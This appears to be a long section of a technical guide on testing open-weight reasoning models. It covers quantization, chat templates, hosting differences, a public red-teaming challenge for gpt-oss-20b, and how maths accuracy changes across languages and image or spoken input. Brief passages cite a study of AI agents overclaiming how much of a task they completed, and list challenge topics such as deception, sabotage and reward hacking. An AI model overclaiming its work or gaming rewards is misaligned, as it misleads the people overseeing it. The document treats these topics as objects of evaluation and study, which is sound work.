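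Quantization also saves time. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model produced 23 tokens a second on AIME problems at full precision and 37 at 8 bits. Accuracy suffered more at 4 bits than at 8, with the reasoning model L1 losing accuracy "significantly" on AIME, a set of hard science questions and a law-school admission test, however long it reasoned. The researchers used only 8-bit models in the rest of their work.

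*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports a milder loss. It reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's weights, activations and stored context to 4 bits. The reduced model performed about as well as the original on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but its accuracy fell by over 2% on the hardest of the set's five difficulty levels. The two studies used different models and rounding methods, so a tester can't predict accuracy from "4-bit" alone.

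A 2-point loss in average accuracy can produce a much larger loss in worst-case accuracy. If a model solves each of ten variants 98% of the time, with independent errors, it solves all ten 82% of the time. At 96% per variant, it solves all ten 66% of the time.

Quantization can also change which mistakes a tester sees. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) examined maths problems that a full-precision model solved but its quantized copy got wrong, and classified each failure by the first error in the solution. Reasoning errors appeared to become rarer after quantization because the quantized models tended to make simpler mistakes earlier, in concepts or in carrying out a step, and only the first error counted. Many of the solutions also contained faulty reasoning further on. A tester who works only with a 4-bit copy might therefore diagnose weak arithmetic in a model that calculates well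 at full precision.

Models are usually quantized after training, but OpenAI quantized most of the gpt-oss models' weights to 4.25 bits during the later stages of training, so the models could adjust to the rounding. It published them in that form, which lets the larger one fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Because the 4-bit version is the original, the losses measured on models quantized after training don't carry over to it.

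All the tests above are in English, so they don't show whether rounding does more harm in Swahili. This matters for anyone who measures a language gap on a compressed model, and testers can check it by running both languages at both precisions. If the gap is 12 points at 16 bits and 18 points at 4 bits, the extra 6 points come from rounding, and a report on the original model should leave them out.

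### Chat templates and hosts

A chat template is the set of markers that show the model where each message begins and who wrote it. OpenAI calls the correct template "critical" for getting the best out of gpt-oss. For example, in a multi-turn conversation, the software should remove the reasoning traces of earlier answers before it sends the next question. Otherwise, the model receives a prompt unlike those it was trained on.

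A template error can also cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. If the software fails to separate the trace from the answer, the extraction program may pick up a figure from the trace, the 180 litres that must drain, instead of the answer, 30 minutes. The easiest way to guard against this is to read a few raw outputs for each language and modality.

Many testers use a hosting company to run the largest models. The host chooses the precision, the template and the length limit, and doesn't always disclose them. Services such as OpenRouter may also send successive requests to different hosts, so a series of samples can come from a mixture of setups.

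*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to deal with differences between hosts. It examines whether AI agents exaggerate how much of a task they have done. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, among other models, and reached these two through OpenRouter. They fixed the host for every run, made ten runs per scenario with each host and reported the results separately for each host. They also ask readers to treat the results as those of "the model served through a fixed provider mixture". In eight of the 200 runs on these two models, the agent delivered no review at first, so the researchers repeated each of these runs once with the same host. The scenarios involve reviewing files, so the study can't show how much a host changes a maths score. A tester can measure that by running the same problems on a local copy and through the host,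 with the same settings.

Even a local copy of a model may give different outputs when a test is repeated with the same settings. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the software handles at once. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Testers should therefore keep the raw outputs as well as the settings.

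### How well do developers evaluate open-weight models?

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, fail to account for risks particular to open weights. It proposes "proportional evaluation" approaches and uses them to review the evaluations of 37 model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family fulfilled approaches PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none of them.

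The count covers only evaluation, so a family that fulfils none of the four may still reason very well, and fulfilling all of them doesn't rule out failures in Swahili. But it suggests that people who adopt an open-weight model can't assume its developer has already done the relevant testing.

Casper and colleagues make a related case for "model tampering evaluations", which test a model after modification as well as in its released form. They focus on misuse, but the idea is just as useful for testing reasoning, because most people will use a derivative or a compressed copy, and developers usually publish scores for neither.

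### The gpt-oss-20b challenge

OpenAI invited outsiders to do such testing in August 2025, when it held a public red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss-20b on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, with a prize fund of $500,000. Entrants had from 5 to 26 August to submit up to five distinct issues with a detailed, reproducible report (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). They had to use a structured format and explain how they had searched. Judges from several laboratories, including OpenAI, scored the severity and breadth of the harm, the novelty of the finding and its reproducibility.

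The choice of the smaller gpt-oss model helped with that last criterion. It needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so entrants and judges could run the same weights on an ordinary computer. More than 5,900 people took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a German research centre. Holistic AI, a company with a top-ten entry, counts more than 600 teams.

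A result can be wrong even if others can rerun the test. One entrant, ndurner, later found that a chart in the submission used the wrong baseline, which had reversed the direction of a result. The corrected report came with the exact prompts, random seeds and code, so anyone with the weights can check it.

Very little of the challenge concerned reasoning failures in the sense used here. OpenAI's list of topics included deception, hidden motives, sabotage, data theft and misuse of tools. The closest topic was reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without solving the task. MCML's team investigated weaknesses in safety guardrails that rely on reasoning, and Holistic AI tested the behaviour of agents. An entrant who submitted a hundred Yoruba word problems that the model got wrong would have scored well on reproducibility but badly on severity of harm.

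Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, criticised this emphasis on new and dramatic problems. A former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, she warned that it should not come at the expense of known limitations, such as differences between languages. OpenAI's own model card, published the day the challenge opened, supports her point. On the translated exam, gpt-oss-20b scored 81.2% in Spanish and 50.1% in Yoruba, even at high effort. Because OpenAI had already published this gap, reporting it could not have won a prize for novelty. Weedon also found it unclear what OpenAI would do with the findings.

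### Recall and repair

A developer's options for acting on a finding depend on whether the weights are already public. OpenAI could withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update, but it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but not the reverse. They conclude that developers should set stricter limits before release, because they then lose most of the controls a host could apply.

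Supporters of open models reply, in an open letter on Microsoft (2026)'s website, that a broad community can examine these models, find their vulnerabilities and improve them over time, while closed models may fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026) reports that the letter appeared after the White House suggested in July 2026 that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week 235 companies had signed, including Google and OpenAI, which had not been on the first list. Anthropic, also missing from the first list, has long argued that open-weight models lack sufficient safeguards against misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biotechnology. Each side has a commercial interest in its position, since many signatories publish open models or sell services to run them, and Anthropic sells access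 to closed ones.

The first half of the reply, that more people can find faults, has good support. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks of open weights seriously, say that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also repair faults. Tse and colleagues note that open weights let people adapt a model to low-resource languages that its developer might not prioritise.

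Repairs to an open-weight model are hard to get to the people who need them. The host of a closed model can correct it for every user at once, but a corrected open-weight model helps only those who install it. If Alibaba fixed a fault in the next version of Qwen, the models developers had already built from earlier versions would stay the same until someone rebuilt them.

The argument about recall is strongest for dangerous capabilities, where one misused copy may be enough to cause serious harm. A model that misreads Kazakh word problems is much less alarming, and the benefit of more testers probably outweighs the harm from old copies that still have the fault. But the people who found and fixed the fault can't update a homework app built on one of those copies, so it will keep giving pupils wrong answers.

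## How do failures on written math problems change with the language?

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), the usual test for typed math problems in several languages. It consists of 250 English word problems translated by hand into ten languages. PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, did surprisingly well in Bengali and Swahili, even though each made up less than 0.01% of its training text.

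MGSM has since become too easy to tell strong models apart. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that by early 2025 the small open-weight model Gemma2-9B scored 78.4% and OpenAI's o3-mini 89.3%. Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in MGSM itself. Two harder benchmarks, MMATH and PolyMath, appeared in spring 2025. Researchers still use them, for example in *LANG* (2026), a paper on training models to reason in several languages. The detailed results below come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't carry over directly to Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

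### Results by language and model size

*MMATH* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 374 problems from American and Chinese competitions and from MATH-500, each in ten languages. GPT-4 first translated the problems, three models revised the translations until all three agreed, and human reviewers then changed 3% of them. All ten languages have more training text than Swahili.

The table shows accuracy in five of the languages. The "Distill" models are smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. All the models except o3-mini are open-weight.

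| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 35.1 | 28.1 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.9 | 62.8 | 56.5 | 50.9 | 49.0 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 52.4 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 30.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 65.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.4 | 80.3 | 71.1 | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 72.6 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
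| o3-mini | 82.2 | 79.5 | 82.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 |

Larger models tend to have smaller gaps, but not in every language. The Thai gap falls from 17 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model to 11 points in the 32-billion-parameter one and 3 points in DeepSeek-R1. The Japanese gap grows from 10 to 14 points over the same range of distilled models and falls only in DeepSeek-R1, to 6 points.

The base model also matters. Distill-Llama-8B is slightly larger than Distill-Qwen-7B and was distilled from the same teacher, but its Arabic gap is 23 points, compared with 7 for the Qwen model.

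Small differences in this table mean little, because Luo and colleagues average over the problem sets rather than over the problems. The 18 problems from the Chinese olympiad together count as much as the 311 from MATH-500, so a single olympiad problem can move a score by more than a point. DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.7 points higher in Spanish than in English, which is too small a difference to show that it reasons better in Spanish.

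### Easier problems can have larger gaps

*PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 languages and sorts 500 problems into four levels of 125 each. The low level has grade-school problems from MGSM, the medium level has exam and easier competition problems, the high level has problems from harder competitions such as AIME, and the top level has olympiad and research-level problems. The problems are parallel across languages because Wang and colleagues translated all of them from English, with experts correcting GPT-4o's drafts, although *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026) describes them as reflecting each language's culture rather than as simple translations.

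The best overall score was 54.6, from the open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, ahead of 52.2 for Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores weight accuracy by difficulty. A top-level problem counts eight times as much as a low-level one, and the low level makes up only a fifteenth of the total. A model that lost 60 points on grade-school problems in Swahili would lose only 4 points overall, so a red-teamer has to look at each level separately.

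This matters because a model can fail most at the low level. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B on the first three levels. The table gives its accuracy, along with Wang and colleagues' measure of how much of each problem is words rather than formulas.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
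| Share of the text that is words | 97% | 44% | 56% |
| English | 96.5 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 64.8 | 40.8 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 45.6 | 28.8 |

In Swahili, the model solved more of the exam problems than of the grade-school ones. In English the order is reversed, so the difficulty of the mathematics can't explain the Swahili result. The most likely reason is that the grade-school problems are almost entirely prose, while the exam problems contain formulas, which look the same in every language and sometimes let a model guess the task. Easy word problems are therefore a good place to start looking for language failures.

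### Five ways to fail in another language

A low score in Swahili doesn't show what went wrong. We can return to the tank problem, typed in Kazakh. Its right answer is 30 minutes.

| Failure | What the output might look like |
|---|---|
| Misread question | The trace restates the question as "when has a quarter drained?" and the answer is 10 |
| Wrong reasoning | The trace restates the question correctly, but divides the 60 litres that should remain by 6 and gets 10 |
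| Arithmetic slip | The trace sets up 180 ÷ 6 and gets 36 |
| Switch of language | The answer is 30, but the explanation is in Russian |
| Endless trace | The trace checks the same step again and again until it reaches the length limit |

Misreading a question and planning the solution badly can both produce the same wrong answer, so a tester can't tell from the answer alone which error occurred. The reasoning trace sometimes helps. On a Swahili problem about oranges, Qwen3-4B's trace included the words "This is confusing", and its solution ignored the condition that one orange was bad.

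Arithmetic slips are harder to count. Kang and colleagues account for the part of the gap between languages that comes from reading the question and writing the answer, then attribute the rest to reasoning, so they count slips and wrong plans together. A tester could separate the two with a program that checks every equation in the trace. If the model does its arithmetic in English even when the question is in Kazakh, slips should be about as common for Kazakh questions as for English ones, and a difference would be worth investigating.

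Reasoning models very often answer in a different language from the question. In MMATH, Distill-Qwen-32B answered in the question's language only 45% of the time, and QwQ-32B 59%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model without the long reasoning traces, did so over 99% of the time. Models can also switch to languages other than English. Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, tended to answer Thai questions in Chinese. A correct answer in the wrong language is not a reasoning failure, but it may be useless to the person who asked.

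Reasoning traces that never end probably explain little of the gap between languages in reasoning models. Wang and colleagues allowed up to about 65,000 tokens, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 typically used 10,000 to 20,000 on the top level. For each of the five reasoning models compared on that level, average traces were only 1.2 to 1.5 times as long in the language with the longest traces as in the one with the shortest, though averages can hide a few runaway traces. Output length varied much more in models without a separate reasoning phase. Llama-3.3-70B's outputs were longest in Korean, at almost eight times the length of those in the language with the shortest.

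### Testing whether the model misread the question

Kang and colleagues tested comprehension by leaving the Swahili question in the prompt but starting the reasoning trace with a correct English restatement of it, then letting the model continue. Qwen3-4B already reasons mostly in English, so the language of the trace hardly changed. The main difference was that the model no longer had to work out what the Swahili meant.

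Swahili accuracy rose from 29.3% to 88.0% on the low level, closing 87% of the gap to English. It rose from 45.6% to 67.5% on the medium level and from 28.8% to 50.4% on the high level. English accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if the inserted sentence helps only by supplying the translation.

The model might have found the right answer in its trace and then written a different one in its final response. But scoring the answer in the trace instead raised Swahili accuracy on the low level only to 31.7%, so writing the answer was not the problem.

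The translation experiment is good evidence that Qwen3-4B fails mainly at reading Swahili. Kang and colleagues also measured how well five models translated ten languages into English, and found a correlation of 0.95 between translation quality and relative accuracy on the low level. The correlation is weaker evidence, because a language with more training text is likely to have both better translation and better reasoning, even if neither causes the other.

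The result is less clear for gpt-oss-20b. Kang and colleagues divide each language's accuracy by the best language's and average the ratios. The translation raised gpt-oss-20b's average from 0.92 to 0.98 on the high level, closing most of the shortfall, but only from 0.91 to 0.94 on the low level. About two thirds of the small shortfall on these easy problems therefore remained, although Kang and colleagues describe the gap as collapsing once the model understands the question. As models get better at reading other languages, other causes may account for more of the remaining gap.

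The two models also differ in how easily a tester can spot a misreading. Kang and colleagues counted a question as misread if the model got it wrong without a translation but right with one, then asked GPT-4.1-mini to identify these cases from the traces. Its balanced accuracy was 72% on Qwen3-4B's traces and 52% on gpt-oss-20b's, compared with 50% for guessing. A small classifier trained on the model's activations reached 86% for Qwen3-4B and 75% for gpt-oss-20b.

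Part of the difference may come from the labels. By chance, the model will get some questions wrong without the translation and right with it, and the labels count these as misreadings. If real misreadings are rare in gpt-oss-20b, such chance cases could make up a larger share of its labeled misreadings, and no detector would find a misreading in their traces.

When Kang and colleagues added a GPT-4.1 translation only where the classifier flagged a misreading, Qwen3-4B's average over ten languages rose from 81.1% to 88.0%. Translating every question raised it to 89.4%, but the selective method translated only 19% of questions. In Swahili it translated 86%, so it avoided few translations there.

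### Testing whether reasoning is weaker outside English

Kang and colleagues' experiment does not show how well a model would reason in Swahili, because the model reasoned in English throughout. Testing this requires keeping the question the same and changing the language of the reasoning trace.

To get reasoning models to think in the language of the question, Luo and colleagues began each trace with a short expression in that language, similar to the "Alright" or "Okay" that often begins an English trace. The share of Distill-Qwen-32B's traces in the question's language rose from 40% to 97%, and average accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.1%.

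The drop was largest in Vietnamese, from 71.1% to 47.0%, and in Japanese, from 60.3% to 37.9%. The English score fell by less than 2 points, and the Chinese score didn't fall. These two languages serve as a control because the model already reasoned mostly in English on English questions and in Chinese on Chinese ones. So the added words did little harm by themselves, and the losses in other languages most likely came from the change in reasoning language.

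Distill-Qwen-32B got 30% of Korean questions right when it reasoned in Korean and 67% when it reasoned in another language. These figures compare traces in whichever language the model happened to use, without any intervention. The model may switch languages more often on some kinds of problem than on others, so the comparison mixes the effect of the language with the difficulty of the problems.

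Luo and colleagues' training experiment avoids that selection. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 3,000 questions, with 300 in each of ten languages. Both copies saw the questions and final answers in the original language, but one learned from reasoning traces in that language and the other from English traces. The copy trained on native traces averaged 61.5% on MMATH, compared with 66.7% for the one trained on English traces. The difference was 15 points in Korean and 9 in Japanese, but less than 1 point in French and Portuguese.

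This comparison also has two limitations. GPT-4o-mini translated the native traces from English, paragraph by paragraph, and may have introduced mistakes. The copy with English traces was also trained on 3,000 traces in a single language, while the other had only 300 in each language. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because on English questions the copy with 300 English traces scored 65.4%, close to the 66.0% of the copy with 3,000.

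Both explanations have support, under different conditions. A model that reasons in English about a Swahili question struggles mainly to understand the question. If it reasons in the question's language instead, its reasoning also gets worse, at least in the models Luo and colleagues tested.

### How much do the models rely on English?

QwQ-32B was more accurate in the languages where it usually reasoned in English. Wang and colleagues found that it reasoned in English for at least 94% of the Spanish, French, Portuguese and Vietnamese questions, but for only 6% of the Japanese and Korean ones and 12% of the Arabic ones. On MMATH, QwQ-32B scored between 77% and 80% in the first four languages and between 64% and 71% in the other three. Spanish, French and Portuguese are also closer to English in other ways, but Vietnamese is not.

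Reliance on English could also explain why Distill-Qwen-32B scored lower in Chinese (61.7%) than in Arabic (65.0%) on MMATH, even though Luo and colleagues describe the models as stronger in high-resource languages such as English and Chinese. The model reasoned in Chinese about Chinese questions but often switched languages for Arabic ones.

The results of instructing a model to use English are hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues told QwQ-32B to respond in English, its score on Russian questions rose from 40.1 to 47.7. Its score on Portuguese questions rose about as much, from 39.4 to 47.5, although 99% of those traces had already been in English. Something other than the language of the trace must have changed, perhaps the language of the final answer, or the difference is partly chance. The Russian gain may have the same cause, especially as the model had almost always reasoned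 in Russian before and only 36% of those traces switched to English.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a more precise test. The researchers took reasoning traces in Swahili or Telugu, translated them into English and gave them to the model in place of the originals. The model usually reached a higher accuracy with the English version. Since a translation should contain the same steps, good or bad, weak reasoning in the original trace can't explain the improvement. The model seems to make better use of steps that are written in English. (The translator may also have tidied up some mistakes, which would make the effect look larger than it is.)

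Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they inserted a translation of the question itself. Translations into English worked better overall than those into Spanish, Arabic, Thai or Telugu. Telugu, which has much less training text, did worst.

These experiments cover only the language the model writes in. They don't show whether the model relies on English in its activations while its trace is in Thai. A tester with the weights could investigate this with activation patching.

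### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to detect a misreading. Kang and colleagues summarise *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) as reporting clear gains in other languages when a model that reasons mainly in English gets more computation per problem. Earlier work on smaller models had found otherwise.

*Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025) gave two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models of 7 and 8 billion parameters longer to reason, and the benefit varied significantly between languages. In low-resource languages, the first steps of the models' reasoning also differed more between runs on the same problem. If a model reads the question differently each time, some readings may be wrong, and extra reasoning may only build on the mistake.

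Higher reasoning effort also cut gpt-oss-120b's accuracy gap between Spanish and Yoruba by about a quarter on MMMLU, OpenAI's translated exam. But MMMLU tests general knowledge, so a wrong answer in Yoruba may only mean that the model didn't recall a fact.

### Traces that the user can read

A pupil in Hanoi needs the steps in Vietnamese to follow a solution, and a teacher needs them in Vietnamese to find a mistake in it. But a model that has to reason in Vietnamese may make more mistakes. The subtitle of *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) describes this trade-off as "Controlling Thinking Language Comes at the Cost of Accuracy".

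The accuracy lost by reasoning in the user's language depends heavily on the model. When Luo and colleagues began the models' traces in that language, Distill-Qwen-32B lost 10 points on average, but the same-sized QwQ-32B lost only about 2 (from 74.7% to 72.5%). 98% of QwQ-32B's traces were in the right language. Luo and colleagues suggest that it may have had multilingual reasoning traces in its training. If so, developers could reduce the loss by training on such traces, though these are expensive to produce for low-resource languages.

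The method used to change the trace's language also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues told QwQ-32B to respond in the language of the question but did not start the trace for it. Its PolyMath score in Arabic fell from 40.0 to 25.9, whereas on MMATH the same model lost less than 2 points in Arabic. PolyMath gives more weight to very hard problems, which may explain some of the difference. But QwQ-32B already wrote 87% of its Arabic traces in Arabic before the instruction, and 96% afterwards, so the change of language probably accounts for only part of the drop, and the instruction itself may account for some of the rest. In Swahili the score fell from 40.0 to 28.0, and even with the instruction only 55% of the traces were in Swahili, so users lost accuracy without reliably getting a trace they could read.

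A compromise is to let the model reason in English and answer in the user's language. When Luo and colleagues asked for this in the prompt, Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.8%, and the share of its answers in the right language rose from 45% to 75%. Distill-Qwen-7B lost 2 points. Training worked better than prompting. The copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on English traces gave 98% of its answers in the language of the question.

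The pupil then gets a Vietnamese explanation written after the answer, but the trace that led to the answer is still in English. Translating the trace helps, provided the translator doesn't silently correct the mistake the teacher is looking for.

A fluent Kazakh speaker can check a Kazakh trace more easily than an English one, but forcing the model to write its trace in Kazakh may cause failures that ordinary users would never see. It is safer for testers to leave the model on its default behaviour when searching for failures, record the language of each trace, and use forced traces in a separate run.

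## How do failures change when the problem is shown or spoken?

This section keeps the problems in English and varies whether they are typed, shown or spoken, after the previous section varied the language of typed problems. Lower accuracy with an image can mean quite different things, depending on what the image contains.

### Three ways to use an image

A tester can render the typed tank problem as an image, in black letters on a white background. The words are the same, so any drop in accuracy is a modality gap. The model may have misread the words, or read them correctly and reasoned worse.

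The tester can also keep the typed text and add a diagram that repeats it, such as a tank labelled "240 litres" with a tap labelled "6 litres a minute". The model doesn't need this diagram, so if accuracy falls, the diagram is interfering. If accuracy stays the same, the tester learns little about how well the model reads diagrams, because it may have answered from the text alone.

In the third version, the text asks only when the tank shown will be a quarter full, and the two numbers appear only in the diagram. Making a typed counterpart requires someone to describe the diagram in writing. Without the diagram, accuracy should fall to almost zero, and a model that still answers correctly must be getting the answer some other way.

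Real exercises vary in how much they depend on their figures. In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan sorted 541 problems with figures from Illustrative Mathematics, an American middle-school curriculum. The figure was necessary in 376 of them and useful but not necessary in another 122. Deciding whether a figure is necessary is partly a matter of judgement, and a second rater who checked 153 problems agreed with the first on 88% of them. An average score on "problems with images" is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the problems require the image.

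### How far accuracy falls

Three studies test models on the same problems in typed and visual form. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) uses images of the text of MATH-500 and of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

*Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CrossMath, a set of 250 number puzzles laid out like crosswords. The rows and columns are equations that share cells, and the model must fill in the missing numbers. Each puzzle comes as an image, a typed table and both together, and human annotators checked that the versions contain the same information. The CrossMath scores below count a puzzle as solved only if every missing number is right.

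*GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turns 1,319 grade-school word problems into sequences of generated pictures, averaging four per problem. In a problem about buying crayons, for example, the model has to count the crayons, read the price on a sign and infer the purchase from the sequence of scenes. People who saw only the pictures answered 91% correctly. The current version of the study includes models from 2026.

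The table shows results for open-weight models.

| Test | Model | Typed | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, rendered text | Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| MATH-500, rendered text | Gemma4-31B | 96.7 | 94.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, rendered text | Gemma4-31B | 76.1 | 66.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, rendered text | Qwen3.6-27B | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| CrossMath | Qwen3.5-9B | 44.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K-V | Qwen3.5-9B | 94.2 | 27.8 |
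| GSM8K-V | GLM-4.6V | 94.7 | 37.8 |
| GSM8K-V | Kimi K2.6 | 95.8 | 47.3 |

The accuracy gap ranges from 3 to 66 points, and the kind of image seems to matter more than the model. Rendered text lowers accuracy the least, but even there, Gemma4-31B's 3-point loss on MATH-500 nearly doubles its error rate, from 3.3% to 6.0%. On the harder GPQA questions, it loses 10 points.

A larger language model helps much less with images than with typed problems. Qwen3.5-Plus, a stronger model that Xu and colleagues used through an API, solved 92.8% of the typed CrossMath puzzles but only 12.4% of those shown as images. Among the models given only images, Qwen3.5-27B filled in the most cells correctly, ahead of the 397-billion-parameter version. Xu and colleagues suggest that the vision components of these models are similar in capacity, so a larger language model doesn't make up for them. Accuracy on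 GSM8K-V also levels off, rising from 27.8% for Qwen3.5-9B to 39.9% for the 27-billion-parameter version and 40.1% for the 122-billion-parameter version. The best of the 34 models, Google's closed Gemini-3-Pro, reached 59.1%.

Progress on other visual maths tests doesn't necessarily carry over to GSM8K-V either. Yuan and colleagues tested five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other developers had trained further to reason. These versions gained between 3 and 4 points on average on three widely used tests (MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision), but lost 0.4 on GSM8K-V.

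An image's appearance can also change the score. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell from 39.9% to 35.1% when Lau and colleagues fitted the rendered text into a square. In CrossMath, removing the borders between cells did more harm than changing the font, colours or background, probably because borders help a model work out which numbers belong to the same equation. Drawing style mattered little in GSM8K-V, where GPT-4o scored 27.3% on cartoon-like pictures and 29.7% on realistic ones.

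### Is the model misreading the image or reasoning badly?

The diagnosis described earlier, in which the tester supplies the correct text, can separate these causes. Lau and colleagues used a variant in which the model transcribes the image itself and then solves its own transcript in a separate run. If *T* is accuracy on typed problems, *V* on images and *E* on the extracted transcripts, the modality gap splits into two parts:

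$$T - V = (T - E) + (E - V)$$

The first part is the accuracy lost because of faults in the transcript. The second is what the model loses when it works directly from the image, although it can solve its own transcript. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B with square images, the calculation is

$$50.9 - 35.1 = (50.9 - 47.9) + (47.9 - 35.1)$$

so about 3 of the 16 points come from the transcript and 13 from working directly from the image. With ordinary rectangular images, the transcript costs almost nothing. All four models in this experiment, which have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, solved their own transcripts about as well as the original text. Lau and colleagues conclude that the models can read the problem but fail to apply their usual reasoning to it.

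They also point out that 133 of the 144 wrong answers Qwen3-VL-8B gave to images, or 92%, were on problems it had transcribed correctly. This is weaker evidence against misreading than it seems, because the model also gets about 122 of the 500 problems wrong when they are typed and would probably have failed most of the 133 anyway. Images added only about 22 errors, and 11 of the 144 wrong answers were on problems the model had transcribed incorrectly, so misreading could still account for up to half of the added errors.

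The transcript comparison is more convincing, but a model may read an image more accurately when told to transcribe it than when told to solve the problem. Some of the 13 points could therefore still come from misreading. A tester can check this by looking at the numbers in the solution. If the image shows 240 litres and the solution starts from 210, the model misread the image, even if its separate transcript is correct.

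Lau and colleagues also trained the models on images of problems they had solved in typed form but failed as images, rewarding correct answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images rose from 70.9% to 82.4%, while the number of problems it transcribed correctly stayed the same. But a copy trained on the same problems in typed form reached 79.3% on images, so most of the improvement came from practice in mathematics. Training on images mattered more for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, raising its accuracy on images by 19 points, compared with 6 for training on typed text.

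The researchers then used activation patching, inserting the trained Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representations of the images into the untrained model. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 75.2%, almost exactly its score on typed problems. This suggests that it could already reason well enough but needed a more usable representation of the image. As with the patch from English to Kazakh, however, the inserted activations may have carried over part of the solution.

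### Why the CrossMath and GSM8K-V gaps are harder to explain

Xu and colleagues also argue that misreading is not the main problem. Their best evidence is that the models made very few errors when converting the puzzle images into tables. A more direct test would be to ask each model to solve the puzzle from its own table, as Lau and colleagues did with transcripts.

Some cells in CrossMath need one calculation, while others depend on a chain of four or more. With images alone, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B falls from 42% on the one-step cells to 6% on the longest chains. Xu and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that misreading can't explain this drop, because the difficulty of reading the image doesn't depend on the number of steps.

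But longer chains also rely on more printed numbers. A one-step answer uses two of them, and a simple four-step chain uses five. If a model reads each number correctly 90% of the time and never makes a mistake in arithmetic, it gets the two cells right with probabilities

$$0.9^2 = 0.81 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Misreading the images can by itself make accuracy fall as the chains get longer. Accuracy also falls with chain length on typed puzzles, so weak reasoning clearly contributes, but the decline on images doesn't show how much.

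Some models may fail simply because they reach their output limit, even if they read the puzzle correctly. Xu and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves and sometimes used up the whole limit without giving an answer. The example command in their code repository, *CrossMath* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), limits each output to 16,384 tokens.

After training on images of other puzzles with worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-9B solved 50.4% of puzzles shown as images, up from 3.2%. Its score on typed puzzles also rose, from 44.0% to 76.4%, so the gap between typed and image puzzles shrank only from 41 to 26 points. The model may have learned to read the grid, to plan the solution or just to finish in time, and these scores don't separate the possibilities.

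GSM8K-V requires the model to do more than read, so Yuan and colleagues tried several substitutes for the pictures. The table shows results for two of the four models they tested this way, GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Input | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Original typed problem | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Written descriptions of the scenes | 55.1 | 47.3 |
| Pictures and the text extracted from them | 33.1 | 24.3 |
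| Pictures alone | 29.6 | 21.9 |
| Extracted text alone | 12.0 | 9.6 |

Transcription solves the problem of rendered text, but it adds only 2 to 4 points here because most of the information in the pictures is not text. Descriptions help far more, yet GPT-4o still scores 40 points lower on them than on the original problems. It scores another 26 points lower when pictures replace the descriptions, so well over half of the total drop occurs without any image input.

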